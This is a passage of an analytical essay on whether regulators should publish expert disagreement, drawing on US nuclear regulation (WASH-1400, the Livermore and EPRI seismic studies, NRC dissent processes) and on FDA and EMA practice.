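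A published objection helps an attacker only if it is specific, the attacker doesn't already know about the weakness, and the attack comes before the repair. Many objections aren't specific enough. An objection that the risk limit is too lax, or that a safety case never defines "severe harm", gives an attacker nothing to use. The most concrete objections are the most dangerous to publish, and they are also the most useful to outside engineers.

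The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case accept that developers may need to restrict some information for security or commercial reasons. They recommend that a developer say that the restricted evidence exists, explain its role in the argument, and let trusted reviewers see it where possible. The same approach would work for dissent. The terminal's regulator could announce that two assessors doubted the leak detectors' reliability, send the details to other operators, and publish the rest once they had fixed the equipment.

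This reply depends on someone checking developers' claims that an objection must stay secret, because a developer embarrassed by an objection has an incentive to call it a security risk. Investigators could also check whether past attackers used published safety reviews. If attackers nearly always relied on weaknesses they had found themselves, regulators could publish most technical objections promptly and withhold only those that would help someone attack a system before its operator could fix it.

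## Did published conflicts over nuclear risk estimates improve decisions?

The arguments for and against publishing disagreement can be tested against two episodes in US nuclear regulation. Experts disputed official risk estimates in print in the 1970s and again in the 1980s, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to respond each time. Supporters of publication would expect outsiders to have found errors in the estimates and officials to have taken more care with them, while critics would expect opponents to have exploited the dispute and the public to have lost confidence.

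Both disputes involved probabilistic risk assessment, a way of estimating the chance of accidents too rare to count. Analysts start with something going wrong, such as a broken cooling pipe, and draw an event tree, which branches wherever a safety system could work or fail. For each system they draw a fault tree, which traces the system's failure back to the broken parts or mistaken actions that could cause it. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the chance of that accident. Adding the chances for all the branches that end in a melted core gives the chance of a meltdown.

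Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and the main pump and its backup each fail one time in 100. If the failures are independent, the plant loses all cooling once in 10 million years. But if a single flood or fire also disables both pumps one time in 1,000, which engineers call a common-cause failure, the risk is eleven times higher. Engineers rarely have enough data to say how often such failures happen, so they rely on judgment, and they disagree.

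### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, began a study to advise Congress on the law that limits the nuclear industry's liability for accidents. The NRC published the final version as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), better known as WASH-1400. According to a policy statement that the NRC's chairman, Hendrie (1979), later sent to Congress, the original press release put a nearby resident's chance of being fatally injured in a reactor accident at one in five billion per year. It also described nuclear plants as about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities.

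The agency had circulated a draft in 1974 and received more than 1,800 pages of comments. Critics attacked both the study's numbers and the way its staff had handled those comments. After Congressman Morris Udall expressed misgivings to the NRC, the agency appointed seven reviewers in July 1977 under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. It chose people with a wide range of views on nuclear safety, including an employee of the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body.

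Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the study's probability of a core melt was too high or too low. They were certain its error ranges were too narrow, but could not say by how much. Some assumptions exaggerated the danger. The study's analysts, for example, gave operators no credit for improvising during an accident, as operators had done in a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Other assumptions, such as the treatment of common-cause failures, probably understated the danger.

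The reviewers also found that the staff had ignored or evaded some cogent comments on the draft, and that the calculations were very hard to follow. They especially criticized the executive summary, which most of the public and policymakers read instead of the full report. Lewis told the NRC that the summary was really a public statement that reactors were safe, and that it should not have been attached to the study.

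They still thought the method was sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. One of them, Frank von Hippel of Princeton, partly dissented in a footnote. He doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that the chance of a core melt was well below the limit that operating experience had already set.

Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that WASH-1400 had most likely overstated the average risk by a factor of 12 and made its error ranges too small by a factor of 13. So an analysis far more favorable to nuclear power still supported the reviewers' main complaint, that the error ranges were too small.

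In January 1979 the NRC accepted the Lewis review. It withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the study's executive summary and stopped treating the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. Staff could no longer use the study's probabilities as the main basis for a regulatory decision, though they could still use them to compare designs. They also had to check how far past licensing decisions had relied on the study. Anyone who asked the NRC for a copy of the study would also receive the Lewis review and the policy statement.

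These changes improved how the agency used a number, and they fit the prediction that officials take more care once critics are on the record. But it took a congressman and a second panel to bring them about. The study's staff had had the comments on the draft for over a year, and those comments alone had not produced the changes.

### How the public reacted

News coverage made the NRC's retreat sound larger than it was. The NRC had rejected the study's summary and overall risk figure but endorsed wider use of its method. That month, Science News ran the headline *Reactor-Safety Study Discredited by NRC* (1979). Viewers of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television broadcast *Nuclear Reactors* heard that opponents of nuclear energy had received a "psychological boost".

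The NRC then had to explain, in reply to one letter, that it had accepted the Lewis report but had not withdrawn its support for WASH-1400. When the Illinois Commission on Atomic Energy (1979) wrote to Hendrie about the press release, the NRC answered that a careful reading would show that the release and the review were consistent. The agency had caused some of this confusion by promoting a single reassuring figure in 1975. Readers who remembered only that figure took its withdrawal as a rejection of the whole study.

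A headline, a broadcast and a few letters cannot show whether public trust fell. A survey would have had to be done in the ten weeks between the policy statement and the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which began on March 28, 1979, and changed public opinion far more than a dispute over error ranges could have.

An agency that kept a study secret also risked losing control of its release. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, the Atomic Energy Commission withheld an earlier study of reactor accidents from the public until someone leaked it in 1973 to that group, a critic of the industry. The NRC was able to publish the Lewis review itself, together with its response.

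### A warning that came too late

WASH-1400 had found that transients (disturbances in a plant's normal operation), small coolant leaks, and human error contributed heavily to the risk of a reactor accident. In September 1978, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and regulation still did not adequately reflect this. At Three Mile Island in March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped, a relief valve stuck open and leaked coolant, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. Part of the core melted. The NRC had given its staff until June 30 of that year to write detailed procedures for using risk assessment.

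The reviewers had published a correct warning six months before the accident, but the regulator had not acted on it. The original finding was more than three years old and had attracted less attention than the one-in-five-billion figure, partly because the report was so hard to read. Publishing a criticism does little for safety if nobody has to act on it by a deadline.

The accident helped the method's reputation because it resembled the kinds that WASH-1400 had singled out. In 1989 the NRC issued a draft of WASH-1400's successor, NUREG-1150, which assessed severe accidents at five plants. The NRC ordered a peer review of the draft because it expected the report to play a significant role in severe-accident policy. The agency had promised in its 1979 statement to make such reviews a regular part of its risk work.

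NUREG-1150 relied on expert panels for questions that could not be answered from data, such as how much pressure a containment building could withstand. Its supporting volumes include individual experts' judgments and reasons alongside the averages.

### Two studies of the same earthquakes

The next dispute began when the U.S. Geological Survey advised that a major earthquake like the 1886 one in Charleston, South Carolina, might happen there again or elsewhere on the eastern seaboard. The NRC paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to estimate the hazard at 69 nuclear plant sites east of the Rocky Mountains. EPRI ran its own study of most of the same sites. Both published their results in 1989 as curves showing each site's yearly chance of shaking harder than a given amount.

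The two studies put the sites in roughly the same order, from most to least hazardous. But Livermore's mean hazards were consistently higher, and a panel of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, described the gap as orders of magnitude. The medians were much closer. Officials could have used either study to choose which plants to inspect first, but they would have struggled to decide whether earthquakes were a serious threat to any of those plants.

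Livermore and EPRI had questioned their experts very differently, according to NRC's *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies*. Livermore sent written questionnaires to individual experts, held no workshops for them, and did not encourage them to discuss their answers with one another. EPRI formed teams that each had a seismologist, a geologist and a geophysicist, gave all the teams the same database, and held workshops on competing theories. EPRI's own analysts chose the models for ground motion, meaning how strongly an earthquake of a given size shakes a site at a given distance, while Livermore asked five experts.

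Livermore identified its experts by number instead of name. Expert 5 predicted ground motions well outside the range of the other four, and at rock sites that model alone could dominate the upper end of the results. *Seismic Working Group Meeting of March 11 1991* reports that McCann and McGuire questioned how Expert 5 had used western US data to build a model for the east.

*Seismic Hazard Evaluation for the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant, Paducah, Kentucky* (Risk Engineering, Inc., 1991) gives median estimates of the peak acceleration on rock that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being exceeded each year at the uranium plant. EPRI's estimate was 0.21 times the acceleration of gravity (0.21 g). Livermore's was 0.25 g without Expert 5 and 0.31 g with Expert 5. When the consultants combined the two studies, they got 0.22 g whether or not they included Expert 5, so readers could not detect the dispute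 from the combined figure.

Both studies had also treated earthquakes as single points, a poor assumption for Paducah because the nearby New Madrid zone can rupture over a long distance. A third analysis that allowed for long ruptures gave 0.31, the same as Livermore's figure with Expert 5. The match is a coincidence, but it shows that the studies' shared assumption could matter as much as their disagreement, and publishing a disagreement does not expose an assumption that nobody disputes.

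### How one expert can decide the verdict

Suppose a regulator asks five experts for the yearly chance that an earthquake seriously damages a plant. Four say 1 in 100,000 and the fifth says 1 in 1,000. The legal limit is 1 in 10,000.

The arithmetic mean adds the five probabilities and divides by five:

(4 × 0.00001 + 0.001) / 5 = 0.000208, or about 2.1 in 10,000.

The geometric mean multiplies the five probabilities and takes the fifth root, which is the same as averaging the exponents. Four experts said 10⁻⁵ and one said 10⁻³, so the average exponent is −4.6, and 10⁻⁴·⁶ is about 2.5 in 100,000. The median is the middle answer, 1 in 100,000.

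| Way of combining the estimates | Yearly chance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, equal weights | 2.1 in 10,000 | Fails |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 2.5 in 100,000 | Passes |
| Median | 1 in 100,000 | Passes |
| Arithmetic mean, fifth expert given a weight of 1 in 100 | 2 in 100,000 | Passes |
| Fifth expert left out | 1 in 100,000 | Passes |

The fifth expert's estimate accounts for 96 percent of the arithmetic mean. The plant fails if that expert's weight is above about 9 percent in a weighted arithmetic mean, or above 50 percent in a weighted geometric mean.

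The right formula depends on why the experts differ. If they hold rival theories and there is a one in five chance that the fifth expert's theory is correct, the arithmetic mean is the right estimate of the yearly chance of damage. The geometric mean makes more sense if all five are roughly measuring the same quantity and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. The median protects the result from one wild answer, but it would be the same if the fifth expert had said 1 in 10.

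The US Department of Energy (DOE), which runs its own nuclear sites, left Expert 5's input out of an early draft of its standard. It restored that input in the next draft, on the grounds that erring on the high side would keep engineering assessments stable until the dispute was resolved. In a comment that DOE (1992) printed with the standard, one commenter objected that this raised the level of shaking engineers would have to consider by 25 to 40 percent. The commenter added that engineers already build in extra caution at many steps, which can double or triple the final demands on a building.

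The final version left Expert 5 out again. By then the expert had changed the disputed model, and DOE's *Seismic Hazard Position* (1992) noted that Livermore's revised mean hazard for the Savannah River site in South Carolina was significantly lower. The standard, DOE's *Guidelines for Use of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Curves* (1992), was supposed to last about two years but stayed in force until October 2001.

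### Why the studies differed

In 1987, Livermore first attributed the gap between the two teams' estimates to their use of different minimum earthquakes, ground-motion models and corrections for local soil. This explained how the calculations diverged, but not why competent specialists with much the same data had chosen such different inputs. According to the National Research Council's panel, later work at Livermore traced the gap to how the analysts had elicited the experts' judgments, and after correcting for this, the estimates differed only by small factors.

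One important cause was a mistake that is easy to make with a questionnaire. Seismologists often describe how frequently earthquakes occur with the formula

log₁₀ N = a − bM,

where N is the yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude M or greater. The value of a sets the overall level of activity, and b sets how quickly earthquakes become rarer as they get larger. The NRC's later guidelines report that Livermore's results had suffered from a lack of correlation between the two values.

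Suppose the records show one earthquake of magnitude 4 or more every ten years. A line with a = 2.2 and b = 0.8 fits this record, and so does one with a = 3.8 and b = 1.2. An expert who finds both lines plausible might write on a questionnaire that a is between 2.2 and 3.8 and b is between 0.8 and 1.2. If a computer then draws the two values independently, it will sometimes pair a = 3.8 with b = 0.8, which implies four such earthquakes a year, forty times the recorded rate. The expert never believed this, but the arithmetic mean gives such extreme cases a lot of influence. An analyst who showed the expert the implied number of earthquakes would probably have caught the error in minutes.

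So some of the published "disagreement" came from an error, not from experts' differing views. This supports the warning in the case for publication that a spread of estimates may contain noise. It also supports publishing the questions and method along with the answers, since outsiders could hardly have found this error in the final curves.

*Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) reported that no fully satisfactory explanation had emerged for the difference between the Livermore and EPRI estimates. According to the NRC's guidelines, even after Livermore revised its estimates, its mean hazards remained systematically higher than EPRI's for shaking with a yearly chance between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. That range usually matters most to a nuclear plant's safety.

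### The rules that followed

In response, the NRC had existing plants examined from 1991 to make sure they could withstand earthquakes under the revised estimates. Then, with DOE and EPRI, it funded the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which began work in 1993. Robert Budnitz, who had served on the Lewis review, chaired it. Some sponsors first wanted the committee to resolve the differences between the two studies, but it decided to write a better procedure instead.

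The committee concluded that earthquake studies disagreed because of their procedures rather than their earth science. It named confusion about the experts' roles as one common source of difficulty. In its most demanding procedure, the experts first hear specialists argue for rival theories and challenge one another in workshops. Each expert then gives a personal estimate and its uncertainty, and afterward estimates what the whole community of specialists would say if it had the same information. A facilitator combines the answers without requiring the experts to agree, and independent reviewers follow the process from early on.

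The committee used this second set of estimates to deal with outliers like Expert 5. On a panel of five with equal weights, one outlier counts for a fifth of the result. But if only one specialist in a hundred shares that view, Budnitz and colleagues argue, a weight of 1 in 100 may represent the field better. They mention an expert in an earlier study who was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity would occur throughout the northwestern United States. In the example above, reducing the outlier's weight from 1 in 5 to 1 in 100 turns a failure into a pass.

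The approach is a sensible way to describe what specialists believe, but it is less suited to finding out whether an outlier is right. The facilitator asks whether a view is representative, and the first scientist to notice a new danger holds an unrepresentative view by definition. The committee also reprinted rules from a study of Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste site in Nevada, that let organizers consider removing an expert who would defend only one theory. Such a rule keeps zealots off a panel, but it could also remove a dissenter with good reasons for holding firm.

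Publishing experts' individual judgments provides some protection against combining them badly. Budnitz and colleagues criticized the equal weighting used in NUREG-1150 because it took no account of the experts' arguments. They allowed a facilitator to use judgment instead of a formula, but expected the facilitator to report the individual curves and arguments along with the combined result, so that others could judge whether the exercise was valid. A reader who thinks the facilitator gave an outlier too little weight can then redo the calculation.

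The National Research Council panel praised the committee's use of workshops and skilled facilitators. It also warned that the full procedure was costly, that some of the statistics were more sophisticated than the data justified, and that combining the estimates by judgment might work at least as well as using a formula. The panel was not sure that experts could assess the views of their whole field.

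The NRC has since extended these ideas beyond earthquakes. Its *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities*, published in 2024 as NUREG-2255, advises staff to represent the "center, body, and range" of the technical community's views. The guidance's ten steps run from defining the problem to documentation and peer review, and its preferred format is a facilitated workshop in which experts challenge and defend their judgments. The NRC left further guidance on how to weight individual experts to future work, so almost four decades after Expert 5, it has a much better procedure for gathering disagreement than for deciding how much each view should count.

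### What publication contributed

Most of the errors were found because someone funded a careful review. The Lewis panel had a year and the cooperation of the NRC's staff. Livermore had to go back to its experts, and SSHAC took four years. A confidential panel with the same time and access could probably have found most of the same flaws. Neither history includes a case where the regulator funded such a review but kept the results secret, so nobody can measure the separate effect of publication.

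Publication helped get the money spent. WASH-1400's critics could read the study, and their complaints reached a congressman who could press the NRC for a review. In the earthquake dispute, the NRC had commissioned only the Livermore study. Because the utilities published theirs as well, anyone could compare the results at 56 sites, and the NRC could not treat Livermore's answer as the only one available. The agency could much more easily have left the discrepancy unresolved if only its own staff had known about it.

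Publication also let outsiders argue about a specific choice. Because Livermore kept its experts' models separate, consultants could report the hazard with and without Expert 5, and DOE's commenters could object to the difference. It is less clear whether this improved DOE's decision. The critics had technical reasons for leaving Expert 5 out, but lower estimates also save the owners of nuclear facilities money, and there has been no earthquake to show which estimate was closer to the true hazard.

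There is little sign that the earthquake dispute alarmed the public. The "considerable consternation" that Budnitz and colleagues describe was over its implications for policy, and the argument stayed mostly among specialists. One likely reason is that, unlike the NRC with WASH-1400, neither side had to take back a simple public promise.

The effect on candor is harder to judge. Livermore withheld its experts' names, which may have made it easier for Expert 5 to give an unpopular answer. Expert 5 later revised the model after sustained criticism. The critics may have found a real error, or the expert may have grown tired of being the outlier. Readers can't tell which from the new curve alone, but a published explanation of the change would help.

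## Does a formal right to dissent correct errors at a nuclear regulator?

Expert 5 was an outsider whom the NRC had paid for an opinion. Disagreeing is more awkward for the agency's own engineers, because nobody asked them to do it and their managers write their performance reviews. Since 1980, the year after the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC has given them a formal way to object.

### Two ways to object

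An employee who objects to a draft can file a non-concurrence. Suppose a metallurgist reviews a draft letter that would let a plant skip an inspection, and she thinks the plant's cracks will grow too fast to skip it safely. Under NRC (2020) rules, she should first talk to her supervisor. If that fails, she writes her reasons on a form that stays with the draft. A senior executive above the person who will sign the letter oversees the response to her form. If the draft goes to the agency's commissioners, her form must go with it, but the executive director for operations, the agency's top career official, decides whether the draft itself mentions her objection. She cannot appeal the response, but once the letter becomes the agency's position, she can file a differing professional opinion against it.

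The NRC (2023) lets both employees and contractors file differing professional opinions. A program manager screens each one and assigns it to the head of the relevant office or region, or a deputy, who decides the case after a panel has studied it. *Stifling Dissent* (Van Schooten and Schwellenbach, 2020), a report for the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, describes the process. The panel has at least three members, preferably from outside the chains of command involved, and one is supposed to come from a list the dissenter provides. Everyone agrees on a summary of the issues. The panel then reads documents, interviews staff and writes a report, and the office head gives the dissenter a written decision with reasons. An employee who loses can appeal to the executive director, or to the commissioners if the office reports directly to them. In 2023 the agency's targets were 135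 business days for the decision and 77 for an appeal.

The panel only advises, and the person who decides may be defending their own office's position. Dissenters can stay anonymous by filing through a surrogate, such as a manager. They still have to do any work the final decision requires of them, even if they think the decision is wrong.

### From automatic to discretionary release

The NRC first planned, in its *Proposed policy and procedures for differing professional opinions*, to publish every employee's statement together with the agency's final response. Today the dissenter has to wait until the case is closed and then request release with or without her name. Management decides what to release and what to black out. Outsiders can request the remaining files under the Freedom of Information Act, subject to its exemptions.

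Discretionary release probably encourages some people to object who would not have done so in public. But outsiders see only the cases that a dissenter wanted to publish and a manager agreed to release, so they cannot tell from these files how often the process corrects errors. In an internal NRC review, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, Harrison (2018) recommended more openness about the outcome of every case. Harrison also noted that the US drug regulator's staff survey results had improved after it made differing opinions much more visible, but gave no figures.

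Employees rarely use either process. From 2010 to 2018 they filed an average of almost 15 non-concurrences and just over three differing professional opinions a year, while the agency made thousands of decisions. Harrison warns against reading much into these counts, since they can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. The senior managers and others whom Harrison interviewed largely agreed that the agency values giving staff a formal hearing enough to keep both processes even if no objection ever changed a decision.

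### Hopenfeld and the cracked tubes

The best-documented test of the system concerned steam generators. In a pressurized water reactor, hot radioactive water from the core flows through thousands of thin metal tubes and boils clean water outside them. If a tube breaks, radioactive material can escape through the steam system, bypassing the containment building that would otherwise trap it.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Voltage-Based Alternative Repair Criteria* explains how the dispute arose. An old rule required plants to repair a tube or take it out of service once corrosion had eaten through more than 40 percent of its wall. The rule suited corrosion that thinned the wall evenly, but tubes had begun to develop narrow cracks instead. Inspectors look for cracks by passing an electromagnetic probe through the tube and measuring the signal's voltage. The probe finds most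 of the larger cracks but measures their depth poorly, so under a strict reading of the rule, plants would have had to repair or retire many tubes that were only slightly damaged. In August 1995 the NRC staff let plants keep using tubes with cracks at the support plates, which hold the tubes in place, if the signal stayed below 1 or 2 volts, depending on the tube's diameter. The staff acknowledged that this could leave some deep cracks in service.

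Joram Hopenfeld, an engineer in the NRC's research office, had been objecting to the use of cracked tubes since 1991. The plants' designers had planned for one broken tube. Hopenfeld argued that if a main steam pipe broke, many cracked tubes could leak at once, and that a jet from one crack could cut into neighboring tubes. He estimated the chance of a large early release of radioactivity at 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. The staff's estimate was 2 in a million, one-fiftieth of his.

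*Differing Professional Opinion on Steam Generator Tube Integrity Issues* (Hopenfeld, 1999), a memo to the executive director, describes years of postponement. The research office came to share Hopenfeld's concern and gave the problem high priority. But after he filed a formal differing professional opinion in July 1994, the agency never convened the panel its procedures required. It planned to address the objection in a new rule, then in a letter to plants, and then in a regulatory guide, but by July 1999 it had completed none of them. Meanwhile, it exempted 17 reactors from the 40 percent rule. Congressman Peter DeFazio had called a meeting with NRC staff in 1993 because he felt misled after nobody told him about the dissent. This is only Hopenfeld's account, though the advisory committee had also urged the staff in 1996 to answer him point by point.

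In his memo of December 16, 1999, Hopenfeld asked the agency to publish it and to appoint reviewers with no links to the nuclear industry. He thought an internal panel would at most prepare the ground for more studies.

### What failed at Indian Point

Two months later, on February 15, 2000, one of the 3,260 tubes in a steam generator at the Indian Point 2 plant north of New York City failed, leaking about 150 gallons a minute. According to *Indian Point 2 Steam Generator Tube Failure Lessons-Learned Report* (Newberry, Donoghue and colleagues, 2000), the reactor shut down safely and the small release of radioactivity was well within regulatory limits.

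The documents do not show that Hopenfeld had predicted the Indian Point tube failure. The tube cracked from the inside, at the U-shaped bend, while the voltage rule he had challenged covered cracks that start on the outside, where a tube passes through a support plate. His memo discussed the Farley and Trojan plants but did not mention Indian Point. He had also feared that many tubes would fail together, but only one failed.

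Newberry and colleagues, who were NRC staff, traced the failure to warning signs that the plant's owner, Consolidated Edison, had missed in 1997. That year, the company's inspectors found a crack of this kind in a similar tube for the first time. Their probes also met obstructions in the bends, and electrical noise obscured some of the signals. The company did not work out what these findings implied for the other tubes. The investigators deliberately did not assess Hopenfeld's objection, which had its own review process, but the failure supports his more general doubts about how reliably such inspections find cracks.

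In July 2000 the executive director asked the advisory committee to review Hopenfeld's case. The tube failure may have prompted the request, but Hopenfeld had been asking for an outside panel since September 1999, so the dates alone don't show whether the failure was the cause.

### What the reviewers upheld

The committee appointed four of its members and a professor from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They met with Hopenfeld and a colleague for one day and with the staff for two, and finished their report in February 2001.

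| Question in dispute | The reviewers' answer |
|---|---|
| Was the voltage rule safe enough? | Yes, and its limits of 1 and 2 volts were cautious |
| Could a broken steam pipe lead to damage in many tubes? | The staff did not understand the process well enough to say |
| Could a jet from one crack cut neighboring tubes? | Probably not, judging by early results |
| Would tubes survive a severe accident in which the reactor stayed pressurized? | The staff had not shown that they would |
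| Had the staff estimated releases of radioactive iodine properly? | No |
| Were the staff's estimates of operator error reasonable? | Yes, if only one tube broke |

The clearest error concerned iodine. In some accidents, radioactive iodine surges from leaking fuel rods into the cooling water. The staff assumed that this release always increased by a factor of 500. Hopenfeld pointed out that the factor seemed to depend on how much iodine was already in the water. The reviewers agreed, and found that the staff had misread the data when they called 500 a cautious figure. They also faulted the staff for assuming that cracks grow at a steady rate, when the agency's own research showed that cracks can grow quite quickly once they link up.

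But Hopenfeld lost on the voltage rule itself. Jet cutting had been the deciding factor in his estimate of 1 in 10,000, and by October 2001 further research had shown that accident analyses could ignore it. The reviewers had agreed that several of the staff's safety findings were unsupported, but they had not concluded that the plants were unsafe.

The staff responded with a plan of eleven activities, which the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards assessed in *NRC Action Plan to Address the Differing Professional Opinion Issues* (2001). For example, the staff would study how sudden pressure loss affects tubes and check whether cracks were growing faster than predicted. The committee judged the plan adequate but wrote that the proposed work on iodine "suggests that the staff does not accept our recommendation". So the staff could resist a correction even after the agency's own advisers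 had endorsed it in print. Most of the plan was research, much as Hopenfeld had expected, though the committee thought the problem needed research.

The dissent improved the agency's analysis almost ten years after Hopenfeld first raised it. As in the earlier nuclear disputes, careful independent review seems to have mattered more than publication. But publication let outsiders compare the recommendations with the plan and see where the staff had resisted them.

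### Peck and Diablo Canyon

Michael Peck's objection to an NRC position on earthquakes had a very different reception. Peck had been the agency's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the California coast, and filed a differing professional opinion in 2013. Newer research suggested that nearby faults could shake the plant harder than its license allowed for. Peck argued that nobody had shown the plant's key equipment would survive such shaking, and that the plant should shut down until somebody did, though he did not say it was unsafe.

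The Associated Press reported on the document in August 2014, before the NRC released it. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, called for the plant to close, and Senator Barbara Boxer, who chaired the committee that oversees the NRC, criticized the agency for failing to act. In September the NRC rejected the objection and released the file, and the plant kept running.

When the advisory committee published its report on Hopenfeld's case, readers got his objections and a detailed assessment of them together. At Diablo Canyon, the public heard about the objection first and couldn't read the agency's full answer until weeks later. This fits the argument that a leak does more damage than disclosure. But three years after the Fukushima disaster, Californians could also understand the danger of an earthquake more easily than the meaning of a 2-volt signal. Without polls from before and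 after each episode, nobody can say how much of the difference between the two cases came from the leak.

Under the NRC's rules, this is likely to happen again. The agency considers release only after a case closes, so any dissent that leaks earlier will reach the public without the official reply.

Other dissenters have had more success. In 2019 an employee who had objected to the agency's position on testing a new kind of reactor fuel lost at first but appealed. The executive director then thanked the employee and said the agency had made or would make several important changes to its processes. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach write that such results are not uncommon at the NRC, although they found few public success stories across the six federal agencies they studied.

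### Whether dissenters pay for it

In January 2018 the NRC's enforcement office circulated an internal study of whether employees suffered for raising concerns. Lochbaum, who then worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, obtained the study through a Freedom of Information Act request and reports its main figures in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (2018).

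The broadest evidence came from surveys of the whole workforce, which nearly 80 percent of staff typically answered. In 2015, 77 percent of respondents said it was safe to speak up at the NRC, and 68 percent said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation. Only 64 percent said that people could take the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal. Twenty percent had heard of someone who got a negative reaction in the past year after raising a differing view. Many of them may have heard about the same case, so this does not mean that a fifth of the staff had suffered reprisals. The study counted about five possible reports of reprisal in three years.

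Surveys of the dissenters themselves gave worse results, but their samples were tiny. In 2016, every respondent who had filed a differing professional opinion reported negative consequences, though Lochbaum acknowledges that "every respondent" could have been one person. The 2013 survey of these filers apparently had nine respondents. In a separate 2013 survey of employees who had filed non-concurrences, three quarters reported poor performance reviews afterward, 63 percent felt excluded from work activities and 25 percent thought they had missed promotions, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). Those percentages could come from as few as eight people.

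The agency blacked out the filers' results before releasing the study, arguing that the figures could identify people because the group was so small. Someone leaked the missing page to Lochbaum, who pointed out that it named nobody and that the survey had been anonymous.

The study, which the NRC released with its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), concluded that fear of reprisal may keep employees from raising concerns, but that the data did not conclusively show that reprisal was pervasive or that the agency had a "chilled work environment". Lochbaum replied that the NRC's own definition of that term requires only that the perception of reprisal not be isolated. Lochbaum has the better argument under that definition, since about a third of respondents did not agree that they could raise any concern safely. The surveys are much weaker evidence of how often managers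 actually retaliate.

These findings complicate the idea that confidentiality protects candor. Dissenters at the NRC could already keep their files out of the public record, at least initially. They seem to have feared their own managers, who would know about the objection even if no one published it.

### The 2026 deadlines

In March 2026 the NRC revised both processes to make them much faster. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) gives the new targets.

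| Process | Previous time | New target |
|---|---|---|
| Non-concurrence | 59 business days, the historical figure | 11 to 15 business days |
| Differing professional opinion | 135 business days, a goal the agency often missed | 11 to 21 business days |

Mike King, the executive director for operations, said staff use the two processes at most about ten times a year, but each case can cause long delays and many of the issues are "not all that safety significant". In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress had also told the agency to keep the effect of a dissent on schedules in proportion to the dissent's importance for safety. A 2025 executive order on reforming the NRC added to the pressure.

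The agency will now rank each objection with a safety screening tool and spend more effort on the important ones. It will check whether it has already answered the same objection, and employees assigned to a case will work on nothing else until they finish. King said none of this would make reviews less thorough. In two pilots, both involving non-concurrences, the agency took an average of 7.5 business days. These pilots provide little evidence about whether a panel can properly investigate a differing professional opinion in a month.

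Support for matching effort to importance extends beyond the current leadership, as Harrison's 2018 review also recommended it. Most differing professional opinions between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days, well over the target of 120 at the time. But Van Schooten and Schwellenbach had already warned in 2020 that faster reviews could be worse or less consistent. They cited a 2018 survey in which most dissenters cared more about whether the processes worked than about how long they took. Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) supports faster licensing but cautions that the wider overhaul must not damage public confidence in the NRC's independence.

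A deadline might have forced the agency to answer Hopenfeld in 1994 instead of passing his objection from one unfinished project to the next. But the advisory committee needed about seven months to sort his good arguments from his bad ones, and a panel with 21 business days would have struggled to do the same. The screening tool could also go wrong in such a case. The staff thought his concerns were not serious because their estimate of the risk was a fiftieth of his, but he was disputing that estimate. If the NRC screens objections using the disputed numbers, it may give the least time to the dissenters who have found a mistake in them.

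Congress may soon have better evidence from the NRC's revision of 47 regulations under the executive order. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) on September 18, Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray asked the agency for every non-concurrence and differing professional opinion about those changes, with management's responses, within 15 days. If the agency complied and Congress published the files, outsiders could check how the agency handled all the formal dissent on a major set of rules, as the original proposal would have allowed. However, some of the employees who dissented may have done so only because they expected their files to stay private.

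## What followed when drug regulators published their internal disputes?

At the nuclear regulator, an engineer's objection is released only if she asks and a manager agrees. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has much less choice about what it publishes. It takes most of its outside advice in public, and when it approves a new kind of drug, it must publish its staff's reviews, including the unfavorable ones. Drug regulation therefore has many more published disputes, and a few of them had large consequences.

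### Where to find the disagreements

Disagreement is most visible in advisory committee votes. A patient or consumer representative often joins the outside experts, and members usually explain their votes aloud. The agency does not have to follow the vote.

The FDA's internal reviews of new drugs are less visible. Physicians, statisticians and pharmacologists each write their own. Since 2007, US law has required the agency to publish these reviews within 30 days of approving a drug with a new active ingredient, along with a summary of any disagreements within the team and how officials resolved them. Managers may not alter a finished review, a protection that the grazing experts at the Bureau of Land Management lacked. But the publication requirement covers only approvals, so the public can learn that a reviewer opposed an approval but will rarely hear that one opposed a refusal. This probably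 makes the agency look more lenient than it is.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) attaches dissenting views to its official opinions. Its committee on human medicines includes a delegate from each EU country. According to *Current european regulatory perspectives on insulin analogues*, members try to reach a consensus and, if they fail, decide by majority, which in 2011 meant at least 17 votes. Outvoted members can add a signed statement of their reasons, called a divergent position, which the EMA publishes with its assessment. It also publishes assessments of drugs it turns down. Readers can therefore find both sides in one document, whereas in the United States they may have to piece them together from a transcript and several hundred pages of reviews released months apart.

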